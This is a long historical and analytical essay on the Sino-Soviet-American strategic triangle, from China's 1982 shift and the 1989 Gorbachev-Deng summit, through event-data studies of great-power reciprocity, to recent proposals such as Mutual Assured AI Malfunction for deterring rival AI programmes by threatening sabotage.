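China began to distance itself from the United States in 1982, seven years before it normalized relations with Moscow. Beijing was angry that the Reagan administration kept selling arms to Taiwan. In a communiqué that August, Washington promised to reduce the sales gradually, but this only partly settled the dispute. Brezhnev had offered China better relations in a speech on 24 March. In September the Chinese party congress proclaimed an independent foreign policy, and on 5 October Chinese and Soviet deputy foreign ministers began talks in Beijing.

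### The three obstacles

A secret party digest, *Excerpts of Talks between Leading Comrades and Foreign Guests (Supplement No. 3)* (1982, Wilson Center Digital Archive), summarizes how Deng Xiaoping explained the new policy to Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Deng said China had criticized the United States by name for supporting Israel but would keep developing relations with Washington. He named three obstacles to normal relations with Moscow: Soviet troops on the border and in Mongolia, the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and Soviet support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia. He did not expect Moscow to remove all three at once and said it could start with one.

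He wanted the border force cut from more than 30 divisions to the dozen or so of Khrushchev's time. His figures were imprecise, since he also spoke of a million Soviet soldiers, far too many for 30 divisions, and the CIA had counted 56 divisions that January.

In March 1984 Deng told Japan's prime minister that Cambodia was the most important obstacle to better relations with the Soviet Union, according to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1984). Deng was in effect asking Soviet leaders to put China ahead of their ally Vietnam, and pressing Vietnam to leave Cambodia could endanger Soviet use of the base at Cam Ranh Bay.

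### From Vladivostok to Beijing

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and made his first large offer to China in a speech at Vladivostok on 28 July 1986. He dealt with the three obstacles very unevenly.

| Obstacle | Offer at Vladivostok | Later Soviet or Vietnamese steps | Still unresolved in May 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops on the border and in Mongolia | Talks on reducing land forces; a partial withdrawal from Mongolia under discussion | One division left Mongolia in 1987; in 1989 Moscow promised to cut 200,000 men in the east | Most of the cuts, and a date for the last troops to leave Mongolia |
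| Afghanistan | Six regiments home by the end of 1986 | Soviet troops left between 15 May 1988 and 15 February 1989 | Soviet arms for the government in Kabul |
| Cambodia | Only a hope that China and Vietnam would make up | Vietnam promised to leave by the end of September 1989 | The withdrawal itself, and who would govern afterwards |

The Soviet offer to withdraw six regiments from Afghanistan was small. Western diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Plan Cutbacks in Afghanistan* (1986) put the regiments at nearly 6,000 men, out of a Soviet force of more than 100,000. Three of the regiments were anti-aircraft units, and the Afghan resistance had no aircraft.

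Gorbachev also said the river border could follow the main shipping channel, reviving a concession Soviet negotiators had made in 1964. East European diplomats called his statement a crucial shift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986), because Moscow had claimed the rivers up to the Chinese bank.

The larger steps began with the INF Treaty of December 1987, which required Moscow to destroy its intermediate-range missiles in Asia as well as Europe. Associated Press' *U.N. Address* (1988) records that a year later Gorbachev told the United Nations he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years, without waiting for a treaty. He gave the details for Asia in Beijing, and they are printed in Novosti's *Visit of Mikhail Gorbachev* (1989), a Soviet collection of documents. Moscow would withdraw 200,000 men from its forces in the east, 120,000 of them from the Soviet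 Far East. It would cut 12 divisions, disband 11 air regiments and remove 16 warships from the Pacific Fleet. Three divisions and all Soviet air units would also leave Mongolia.

The east would thus account for two-fifths of the total cut, although the CIA had estimated in 1985 that the region held little more than a quarter of Soviet ground forces. Gorbachev may have been especially keen to satisfy China, or half-empty divisions there may have been the easiest to give up.

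China and the Soviet Union dealt with Cambodia last. *How the U.S. Should Prepare for a Sino-Soviet Summit*, from the Heritage Foundation, put the Vietnamese force there at 120,000. On 5 February 1989 the Chinese and Soviet foreign ministers issued a statement, which their envoys to the United Nations circulated to its members (Li and Belonogov, 1989, *Letter dated 10 February 1989*). The ministers noted Vietnam's decision to withdraw by the end of September and said that outside powers should gradually stop arming the Cambodian factions. China wanted a coalition of all four factions under Prince Sihanouk, the former ruler, but Moscow would support one only if the factions agreed to it. Moscow also refused to demand the dismantling of the government Vietnam had installed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China OKs Soviet Summit in Mid-May*.

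China therefore agreed to a summit with one obstacle gone and the other two being removed. This was close to what Deng had told Zia he would accept.

### The summit and the border agreement

Gorbachev met Deng in Beijing on 16 May 1989, while protesters filled Tiananmen Square. Two published versions of their talk survive, both selective and both in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. *Meeting between Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping (Excerpts)* (1989) comes from Gorbachev's memoirs. *Excerpts from the Meeting between Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping* (1989) comes from Deng's selected works and leaves out everything Gorbachev said.

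In both versions Deng dismissed much of the old ideological quarrel as empty talk. He went through the territory Russia had taken, then said the real problem was that Moscow had not treated China as an equal. Stepanov-Mamaladze, a Soviet participant, called the account of lost territory a lecture in his notes (*Notepad of Teimuraz Stepanov-Mamaladze, 16 May 1989*). In the memoir Gorbachev disputes some of the history but accepts "a certain culpability" for more recent events. This part of the memoir is probably reliable, because a Chinese official, Dai Bingguo, also said afterwards that the Soviets had admitted some mistakes, according to a record in the UMD Digital Archive.

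In 1989 Deng told Gorbachev that the old border treaties were unequal, but said China would still settle the border on the basis of them and that Gorbachev need not reply to his complaints. China no longer insisted, as it had in 1969, that the Soviet Union first admit the treaties were unequal.

Moscow hoped the joint communiqué would fill the gap left by the 1950 alliance, according to a Soviet record from February in the UMD Digital Archive. But neither side promised military help in the communiqué, and China reaffirmed that it would form no alliances. Each side also promised not to use a neighbouring country's territory to threaten the other, which plainly covered Mongolia and Vietnam.

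On 16 May 1991, while the Chinese party leader Jiang Zemin was visiting Moscow, the Soviet Union and China signed an agreement on their eastern border. The agreement set the border along the main river channel, which put Zhenbao on the Chinese side. It left out the islands near Khabarovsk, which had stalled the 1964 talks and which Russia and China did not settle until 2004. The Los Angeles Times (1991) described that month's communiqué as more direct than the one from 1989, which had touched only "gingerly" on the worst disputes.

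### Why the hostility ended

Soviet economic trouble is the most obvious explanation, but it did not produce concessions until four years after Deng pointed to it. In 1982 he told Zia that Moscow wanted talks because its economy was in bad shape and it was isolated abroad. Deng also predicted that Brezhnev's successors would not change Soviet policy, because it followed from a global strategy and not from whoever was in power. His prediction held under Andropov and Chernenko, but Gorbachev changed the policy.

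That makes new ideas in Moscow a better explanation for the timing. Gorbachev thought the Soviet Union could be safe with fewer troops, and he announced large cuts without asking China to match them. If he had only been short of money, he would have had reason to bargain for something in return. The economy still mattered because it made his ideas easier to defend to colleagues. The withdrawal from Afghanistan also had its own causes. The war was going badly, and in November 1986 the Politburo was already discussing how to leave within two years.

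China had changed too. Deng wanted investment to go into growth, and in 1985 he announced that the army would shed a million men, which he could hardly have done if he had expected a Soviet invasion. The scholar Li Yinan traces the improvement in relations with Moscow to Deng's new view of the world in the mid-1980s and to the secret and public signals he sent the Soviets. In one, passed through Romania's Ceaușescu, he offered to meet Gorbachev if the obstacles could be overcome.

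At the summit Deng said he had sent that message because the Vladivostok speech showed him a possible turn away from rivalry between Moscow and Washington. He seems to have had the order wrong, because other accounts date the message to October 1985, nine months before the speech. Better Soviet-American relations probably made the settlement easier, especially by leading to the removal of the missiles in Asia, but they do not explain why Deng first reached out.

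Soviet ideas best explain why Moscow made the concessions, and Beijing accepted them before they were complete because of its own priorities. This assessment could change if Moscow opened more Politburo records, since much of the evidence about Gorbachev's motives comes from his own accounts.

### What China was still worth to Washington

American officials did not expect the Sino-Soviet summit to recreate the old alliance. Winston Lord, the ambassador in Beijing, spoke of "inherent limits" to the two countries' relations. The Heritage Foundation thought the United States would benefit if Moscow met China's demands, provided it did not move the withdrawn troops to Eastern Europe. In February 1989 President George H. W. Bush visited Beijing, and Deng told him he hoped for a relationship of mutual trust and support.

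After the summit all three powers were on fairly good terms with one another, probably for the first time. That ended less than three weeks later, on the night of 3 June, when the Chinese army began shooting its way through Beijing to clear the protesters, killing hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. Washington imposed the arms embargo described in The Diplomat's *When George HW Bush Met Zhao Ziyang* (2016) and suspended high-level military visits.

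The Tiananmen killings ended most of the military relationship between the United States and China, but its purpose, opposing the Soviet Union, was already fading. By early 1989 Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and American inspectors were watching the Soviets destroy missiles on Soviet soil. If Brezhnev had still been in power, Bush would have had a much stronger reason to restore the arms sales.

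Some cooperation continued. In July 1989 Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing to keep contact open, and in 1990 he renewed China's normal trading terms. Press reports suggest that the stations in Xinjiang went on monitoring Soviet missile tests after June 1989, though it is unclear for how long. In November 1990 China abstained and let the United Nations authorize force against Iraq, and in October 1991 China and the United States both backed the Cambodian peace agreement. Trade was the most durable tie, and it had never depended on the Soviet threat.

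Military links between the United States and China did not recover. In 1990 China abandoned the American project to improve its F-8 fighters, and it soon turned to Moscow for Su-27s. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In September 1992, Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, partly because he was seeking re-election and the aircraft were built in Texas. He also no longer needed China against Moscow, so angering it carried less risk.

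### Whether Washington could split Russia from China

Some American officials now want to repeat the manoeuvre of 1971 with the roles changed, by drawing Russia away from China. Commentators call this a "reverse Kissinger" or "reverse Nixon". In October 2024 Donald Trump said of the two countries, "I'm going to have to un-unite them." In February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that it would be bad for the United States if Russia became China's permanent junior partner, though he doubted that Washington could ever separate them completely. *Trump's Reverse Nixon Strategy* (Berke, 2026) describes the aim as bringing Russia in and shutting China out.

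The case for trying to separate Russia from China starts from Russia's weakness. Reid opposes the idea in *The China-Russia Axis* but lists frictions that its supporters can use. China's economy is nearly nine times the size of Russia's, China is displacing Russia in Central Asia, and Russian security officials privately call the Chinese "the enemy". Western sanctions have also made Moscow more dependent on Beijing, so relaxing them might give Russia more room to act alone.

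Reid answers that Washington has no split to exploit. Moscow and Beijing no longer argue about Marxism, and both want to reduce American power. A Council on Foreign Relations report quotes their joint promise of May 2024 to coordinate more closely against American "dual containment". In Brookings' *America's lost advantage in the strategic triangle* (2026), Patricia Kim argues that their partnership limits what Washington can do. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), she also argues that strained American alliances have further reduced Washington's leverage.

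The historical comparison favours the sceptics. The United States did not cause the Sino-Soviet split, which was about a decade old when Kissinger reached Beijing.

| | China in 1969 | Russia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with its partner or former partner | Border battles and hints of nuclear attack | Joint military exercises and heavy trade |
| The shared border | Disputed | Settled in stages from 1991 to 2008 |
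| Threat its leaders feared most | The Soviet Union | The United States and NATO |
| What Washington could offer | A counterweight to Moscow, and troop withdrawals from Taiwan | Relief from sanctions, and concessions over Ukraine |
| Who would pay | Mainly Taiwan | Ukraine and America's European allies |

The third row matters most. China turned to the United States because it feared the Soviet Union more, whereas Russia would have to turn to the country its leaders consider their main opponent. Putin would also risk his partnership with China, which he has relied on throughout the war in Ukraine, for American promises that the next president might withdraw.

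A more modest policy could still loosen the partnership a little. But Moscow could accept sanctions relief and keep its ties with Beijing, which would bring it closer to being the pivot itself.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders, in Shenzhen, China. They planned to discuss Ukraine and nuclear arms control, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi, Putin begin historic meeting with Ukraine war on agenda* (2026). The meeting ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, and analysts doubted that it would change the main disputes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* (2026) thought all three leaders had gained politically. Nixon had been able to visit Beijing and Moscow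 separately, three months apart, and bargain with each while the other worried, whereas Trump met Xi and Putin together in Shenzhen, with Xi as host.

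## Historians and statistical studies on who moved first and who gained

Historians dispute that Nixon planned his manoeuvre and that it gave Washington leverage over both Communist powers, though people who want to repeat it tend to assume both. Political scientists have also tried to measure how the three powers reacted to one another by turning forty years of news reports into scores.

### Why China and the United States came together

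It is hard to say who moved first. According to Chen and Wilson, China responded with unprecedented speed when Washington proposed in autumn 1968 to resume the Warsaw talks. In January 1969 Mao had the major newspapers print Nixon's inaugural address, which hinted at better relations with all countries. But the day before the address appeared, Nixon told reporters that he would not change policy until Beijing gave some positive sign. Chinese newspapers immediately resumed their attacks on the United States. In February a Chinese diplomat defected to the United States, and Beijing cancelled the Warsaw meeting.

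The most common explanation for China's rapprochement with the United States is that China feared a Soviet attack. The marshals' report of September 1969 and Kissinger's report on his first talks with Zhou both support it, and so does a conversation from before the border battles. On 1 October 1968, six weeks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Mao told Albania's defence minister, Beqir Balluku, that Yugoslavia had become China's "indirect ally" because it had problems with Moscow. China had denounced Yugoslavia as revisionist for years, so Mao was already willing to treat an ideological opponent as an ally if it was at odds with Moscow.

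Fear explains the timing less well. It peaked in October 1969, but Zhou did not invite an American envoy until December 1970, when the border had been quiet for over a year. Mao's biographer Philip Short has argued that Mao started the border fighting to win over the United States. Mao's complaint after the second battle counts against this: "We are now isolated. No one wants to make friends with us."

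Another explanation is that Nixon needed help to get out of Vietnam. Kissinger's July 1971 talks with Zhou support this explanation, because Kissinger tied most of the American withdrawal from Taiwan to the end of the war. Nixon's handwritten notes for his trip to Beijing also list Indochina first among the things Washington wanted. But the war does not explain why Washington kept courting China after the Paris agreement of January 1973 ended the American part in the fighting.

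Chen Jian, who edited the Chinese documents with Wilson, put more weight on Chinese politics in his book *Mao's China and the Cold War* (2001). He argued that Mao's revolution was losing momentum at home, which made it easier to stop treating the United States as the main enemy. Mao's talk with Balluku offers some support. Mao said that students had once been the vanguard of the movement but had "lagged behind", and that it was hard to overthrow a government, such as France's, that could still supply its people. But the loss of momentum does not explain why Mao turned to Washington, since he could have made peace with Moscow instead. Chen's account also has to allow for the party congress of April 1969, which left radicals in control of the Politburo.

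In *Constructing the U.S. Rapprochement with China* (2005), the international relations scholar Evelyn Goh argued that American officials had to stop seeing China as a reckless menace before they could imagine it as a partner, and that this change began well before Nixon took office. The State Department's 1963 study of the Chinese bomb fits this account. So does Nixon's 1967 article "Asia after Viet Nam", which Mao read carefully. In it, Nixon still called China a great threat but urged Americans to come to grips with its reality.

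American officials had noticed the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing much earlier. Publishers Weekly's review of *Friends and Enemies*, by the historian Gordon Chang, summarizes his argument that every administration from Truman's to Johnson's saw the two countries' conflicting interests and encouraged a rift. Yet by Chang's account Eisenhower came close to ordering a nuclear strike on China in 1955, and Kennedy wanted Soviet help against the Chinese bomb. Knowing about the split did not make Washington friendlier to China, which supports Goh's point that something else had to change. But the new ideas cannot explain the timing, because Nixon justified a missile-defence system partly by the threat from China on 14 March 1969, more than a year after his article.

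The historian Lorenz Lüthi doubts that anyone planned the outcome. In his view, none of the three governments had a detailed policy towards the other two in 1969, or the means to carry one out. Nixon ordered a review of China policy on 5 February, but his National Security Council did not discuss the result until 14 August. In China, the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the institutions that made foreign policy. Zhou protected the four marshals by sending them to work in Beijing factories, and they lost a month because Chen Yi did not know how far they could depart from Lin Biao's official line. Moscow threatened China while offering talks, and tried without much success to rally other Communist parties and Asian governments against Beijing.

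Lüthi's account fits the confused signals of 1969 better than any account based on a master plan, but it explains less well why both governments kept trying to make contact. Nixon had a fairly steady aim, even without a plan. Within three months he used a senator, two foreign presidents and an ambassador to reach Beijing, and contacts resumed even after the invasion of Cambodia interrupted them.

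The Soviet threat is still the best explanation for why China wanted a partner and chose the United States. It explains much less about why Washington was willing. The change in American ideas seems necessary to explain that, because Hyland's memorandum of August 1969 shows that a White House adviser could see the same threat as a convenient way to get rid of China's bomb. The Vietnam War probably made Nixon more eager.

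### Who had leverage over whom

It is hard to identify concessions that Nixon won because of the triangle, although the usual American account is that being the pivot in the 1970s let Washington win them from both Moscow and Beijing. Nixon signed agreements in the two capitals within about three months of each other in 1972, but the opening to China probably hastened the Moscow summit without causing it, and Zhou's hints about Vietnam did not prevent Hanoi's offensive.

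Washington could not keep the pivot position by its own efforts either, because a pivot depends on the other two powers staying hostile to each other, and they can choose to reconcile. The Asan Forum's *The Sino-Russia-US Strategic Triangle* observes that dominant powers tend to take their partners for granted, and that in the 1980s Washington failed to notice how fast relations between Beijing and Moscow were improving.

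The case that Beijing gained most rests on how little it gave in return. The United States promised to withdraw its forces from Taiwan and gave China intelligence on the Soviet army and, later, military technology. Beijing also took China's seat at the United Nations in October 1971. Washington had wanted to keep a seat for Taiwan, but this was hard to argue for while Kissinger was in Beijing arranging Nixon's visit. China made no alliance with the United States, put no decisive pressure on Hanoi and refused to back sanctions on Iran. Still, Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan, and China's opening to the United States angered North Vietnam, which later became a Soviet ally on China's southern border.

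Others argue that Moscow drove events, because its build-up in Asia pushed its two rivals together. This is a persuasive account of what caused the realignment but an odd account of leverage, since Soviet leaders got the opposite of what they wanted.

The historian Sergey Radchenko explains Soviet behaviour differently. In an interview with the podcast host Jordan Schneider about his book *To Run the World*, he argues that Soviet leaders badly wanted their country to be recognised as a legitimate great power. By the late 1950s communism was plainly not producing the material abundance it was supposed to, so they needed praise from abroad to show their own people. American praise mattered most because it came from the other superpower.

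In Radchenko's clearest example, from 1945, Stalin abandoned rebels he had armed in Xinjiang, and China's Nationalist government gave up its claim to Mongolia, which Moscow had long controlled. Stalin lost influence in Xinjiang but made his control of Mongolia legitimate. Radchenko does not claim that prestige explains everything. When Stalin dropped a plan to land troops on the Japanese island of Hokkaido that year, he may have feared the atomic bomb, wanted to keep working with Washington, or both.

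A wish for American recognition would help explain why Soviet leaders received Nixon in May 1972, two weeks after he had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports. It would also explain why they kept proposing joint action against China, since a pact between the two strongest powers would have confirmed their equality, though fear of China explains those proposals just as well. But a detail from Radchenko's book suggests that Moscow valued the relationship with Nixon for its own sake. Brezhnev and Andropov, then head of the KGB, offered to find damaging information about American senators to help Nixon survive the Watergate scandal. If they wanted American approval that much, Washington had leverage over Moscow that did not depend on China.

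On this evidence, Beijing got the best deal in the early 1970s. Washington had the strongest position, but historians who credit the triangle with every Soviet concession probably overstate China's influence.

### How to score a friendly or hostile month

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), the political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tried to measure these reactions directly, using three sets of event data on relations among the three powers between 1948 and 1989. An event is a reported act by one state towards another, such as a protest, a trade agreement or an attack.

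One widely used data set, the Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), draws on more than 70 public sources. Its coders placed each event on a 15-point scale from cooperation to conflict, and each point carries a weight. A state's net cooperation towards another state in a period is the total weight of its friendly acts minus the total weight of its hostile ones. For example, if Moscow makes Beijing an offer with a weight of 20 and a threat with a weight of 30 in one month, its net cooperation towards Beijing for that month is −10.

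With three powers there are six series of scores, because each power acts towards two others. Goldstein and Freeman analysed them with vector autoregression, a method that predicts each series from the recent past of all the series. A simplified equation for Soviet behaviour towards China is

*S*ₜ = *a* + *b* *S*ₜ₋₁ + *c* *C*ₜ₋₁ + *d* *A*ₜ₋₁ + error.

Here *S* is Soviet net cooperation towards China, *C* is Chinese net cooperation towards the Soviet Union, and *A* is American net cooperation towards China. The small *t* marks the current month and *t* − 1 the month before. Each coefficient captures a different habit:

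- *b* measures inertia, the tendency of a government to go on doing what it did last month.
- *c* measures reciprocity. If it is positive, Moscow answers Chinese friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility. If it is negative, Moscow becomes friendlier when China bullies it.
- *d* measures the triangular response, meaning how Moscow treats China after seeing how the United States has treated China.

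### What the statistical studies found

*Reciprocity in International Studies*, a survey of the field by Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), summarizes the results of Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street*. All three powers showed inertia and tended to return the treatment they received. None became more cooperative after hostile treatment. Goldstein and Freeman found a triangular response only between the Soviet Union and China. When the United States got on better with both of them, they became more hostile to each other, as if each were punishing the other for dealing with Washington. Crescenzi and colleagues infer that the United States had more influence in the triangle than the other two.

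Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, similarly found a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity, with uneven links among the three relationships.

In a related study, *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff extended the COPDAB scores for the Soviet-American pair to the end of 1989. They found that every 100 extra points of American net cooperation went with 24 extra Soviet points in the same month, after allowing for Moscow's own recent behaviour.

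The size of the response changed a great deal from one president to the next.

| President | Soviet points for each 100 American points in the same month | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Truman (from 1948) | 56 | Yes |
| Eisenhower | 25 | Yes |
| Kennedy | 39 | No; only 35 months of data |
| Johnson | 3 | No |
| Nixon | 19 | Yes |
| Ford | 19 | Yes |
| Carter | 11 | No |
| Reagan | 46, and 21 more the next month | Yes |

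The figure under Nixon is only a third of Truman's, whereas one might expect a high figure if the opening to China had made Moscow much more responsive to Washington. This is weak evidence against American leverage, because the model leaves China out and measures only how closely Moscow matched American behaviour month by month. A single large concession could matter more than any amount of matching.

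A same-month figure also cannot show who moved first, because a summit can raise both scores at once without either side having responded to the other. The Soviet score, for example, peaked in November 1985, the month of the Geneva summit.

Schneider and colleagues also found that the Soviet score rose by about 35 points when Gorbachev took power and stayed higher afterward. They estimated that the American score would have had to be about 145 points higher in one month to produce the same rise. They found no additional effect from Gorbachev's unilateral arms initiatives, and they did not find that American policy became measurably more hostile when Reagan took office.

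Other researchers doubt that the three powers responded to one another month by month. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward found in 1990 that each power mostly followed its own past behaviour. Each relationship had a normal level of friendliness or hostility and gradually returned to it after a crisis. On this view, reciprocity is a norm that limits policy over years, and an apparent quick reply is often a brief departure from routine.

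The finding of a triangular response looks fragile too. Goldstein (1995), in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, used the earlier results to model relations between the United States and China. Crescenzi and colleagues report that the evidence favoured a two-player model over one with more players, so the Soviet Union could be left out for this pair. The model implied that partial reciprocity is surprisingly effective at making cooperation possible. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied the method to 12 pairs in that region. They found reciprocity in most pairs but significant responses to American actions in only a few.

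Goldstein and Freeman concluded from forty years of data that cooperation among the three powers had gone far enough to rule out a return to major hostility. They were too optimistic and did not anticipate the war in Ukraine.

### Where the documents and the numbers disagree

The documents and the statistics both indicate that governments change course slowly. Nixon's review of China policy, for example, took half a year. Both also indicate that Gorbachev made a lasting difference, and that Moscow and Beijing each resented the other's dealings with Washington.

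Historical accounts and statistical studies differ on the effect of threats. In the statistics, no power became friendlier on average after hostile treatment, but in autumn 1969 Soviet threats helped bring China into negotiations. Both findings can be right if 1969 was an exception, since an average over forty years can easily hide one. Net scores also misrepresent such a crisis, because Moscow's offers of talks offset its nuclear hints and make a very tense month look almost neutral.

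The historical record and the statistics disagree more about the role of the third power. Kissinger, Brzezinski and the four marshals all thought constantly about how the third country would see their moves, yet the statistics show a triangular response in only one of the three relationships. Leaders may have talked about the triangle more than they acted on it. But Moscow may also have reacted in opposite ways at different times. The American opening to China seems to have made Moscow slightly keener on a summit in 1971, while the normalization of US-Chinese relations seems to have made it stall over SALT II in late 1978. Those two reactions would partly cancel out in an average.

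Event data also leave out most of the secret diplomacy between Washington and Beijing. Coders work from public reports, so they could not record Yahya Khan's messages when he passed them on, or Kissinger's briefing of Ye Jianying on Soviet forces. Some of Nixon's messages also took more than a month to arrive. A model that measures responses after a fixed interval can therefore count a slow reply as no reply, and in bad cases it can even give the estimated response the wrong sign.

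Historians have also made large errors. The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* argues that many analysts overstated the importance of the border dispute for decades, and that observers repeatedly misjudged relations between Moscow and Beijing. A striking document can mislead a historian as badly as an average can, especially when American files are open and most Soviet and Chinese files are not.

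A few records would help a great deal. The marshals' report from the spring of 1969, which was still classified when Lüthi did his research, might show whether anyone in Beijing was considering the United States before the war scare. Politburo minutes from July to October 1971 could show whether Nixon's China trip changed the date of the Moscow summit. Soviet papers from 1969 might show whether Kosygin and Brezhnev really disagreed about China, as their behaviour suggests, or were playing friendly and threatening roles by agreement. Researchers could then add the secret messages to the event data, date each one by when the other side received it, and rerun the tests.

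## Studies and simulations of attacks on a rival's AI programme

In 1969 Moscow sounded out Washington about destroying China's nuclear sites, and writers on AI now discuss similar attacks on the data centres that train and run AI systems. Most consider only the United States and China, so they say little about which other countries an attacker would consult beforehand.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

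Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

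1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons so fast that it would dominate its rivals, and might even cancel out their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals would not believe a promise of good behaviour. They would also fear that it might lose control of the system.
3. They could stop it, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres, fragile chip supply chains and badly protected software.
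4. They will therefore threaten sabotage, from hacking up to bombing, and a state that expects this will not make an open bid for dominance.

MAIM also includes recommendations that states agree on a ladder of responses starting with mild sabotage, keep discussing which AI work they consider intolerable, and let others inspect their data centres. Another is that states avoid shielding the centres so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states can reliably check one another's projects.

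Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because a state would sabotage its rival's AI programme before it was finished rather than retaliate afterwards. If that comparison holds, the best Cold War precedents are the American plans in 1963 and 1964 to stop China from building a bomb and the Soviet hints in 1969 of a strike on China's nuclear sites. Neither stopped China's weapons programme.

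### Objections and replies

A state can sabotage a dangerous project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM, and that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects anyway. David Abecassis objected that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most forecasts put this at months or years.

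The first reply is fair, but it doesn't make attacking on a guess any safer. The CIA's 1973 estimate of when China would have a missile that could hit Moscow was about six years too early, and software is harder to observe than a missile, which can be photographed.

Critics also say that no clear line separates acceptable AI work from work that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They add that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how devastating the attack would have to be. If talking fails, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rival to understand an early act of sabotage as a warning. This is optimistic, since Mao seems to have meant the Zhenbao ambush as such a warning,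 but it mainly made Soviet leaders wonder what China would try next.

A third objection, from Peter Wildeford and a co-author, is that MAIM lacks the reliable punishment and the certainty about who attacked that helped nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it needs neither, because sabotage removes the project itself. A government that expects to lose its project has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur is.

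This explains how the threat of sabotage could deter, but not what happens after someone carries it out. If there are only two AI powers, the victim can guess who attacked it, but with three it may retaliate against the wrong one, and a saboteur might count on that mistake.

Some critics doubt that an attack would hurt the victim enough to deter it. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or keeps going and is attacked, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even then, because the racing state would have to spend money and effort on protecting its sites, and would reveal its intentions if it did so despite warnings. This is a weaker case for MAIM, since slowing a rival is worth much less than stopping it, especially if a third power carries on at full speed.

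Hendrycks and Khoja mention other countries only briefly. They suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. They also think a racing state's own allies would be alarmed, because the allies too would suffer if that state lost control of its AI. They do not discuss whether those allies would help the saboteur, warn the target or stay out.

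### The odds of a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, could tempt states into preventive war. They identify what makes such wars more or less likely and consider three scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

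In theories of preventive war, a government's decision to attack usually depends on how far it expects the balance of power to shift, how sure it is, whether an attack would prevent the shift, and what losses the attack would bring. These factors may explain the difference. A state trying to prevent a monopoly is usually behind and has to act on a forecast about a technology that may turn out weaker than expected, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it.

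The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. A third AI power would make a monopoly even harder to defend, because the leading power would have to stop two programmes, and an attack on one would alert the other.

### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, doubts that MAIM's threats are believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. If so, a government would not face a single moment at which it had to attack or submit.

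Mazarr therefore proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also recommends that the United States watch foreign AI projects closely, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and above all make its data centres and society able to withstand attacks. The weak point of his argument is the forecast that AI will progress gradually. Progress may be much less gradual if AI systems come to do most AI research themselves, and Mazarr concedes that governments might act rashly if they merely believed that a sudden shift was coming.

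*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or to slow it down. It is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Soviet-American nuclear rivalry. A data centre that keeps working after an attack is somewhat like a missile submarine at sea, which can survive a first strike.

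This advice conflicts directly with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage works, whereas RAND recommends making them hard to disable so that nobody is tempted to try. A government that follows RAND's advice for defensive reasons could look to a believer in MAIM as if it were preparing a bid for dominance.

A third AI power could harden its own data centres against any attacker, but the other RAND idea, a promise between Washington and Beijing, would cover only those two countries. Mazarr does not discuss other AI powers. In 1972 Beijing objected that Moscow's proposed treaty with Washington left China unprotected, and a country with the third-best AI industry could reasonably make the same objection to this promise.

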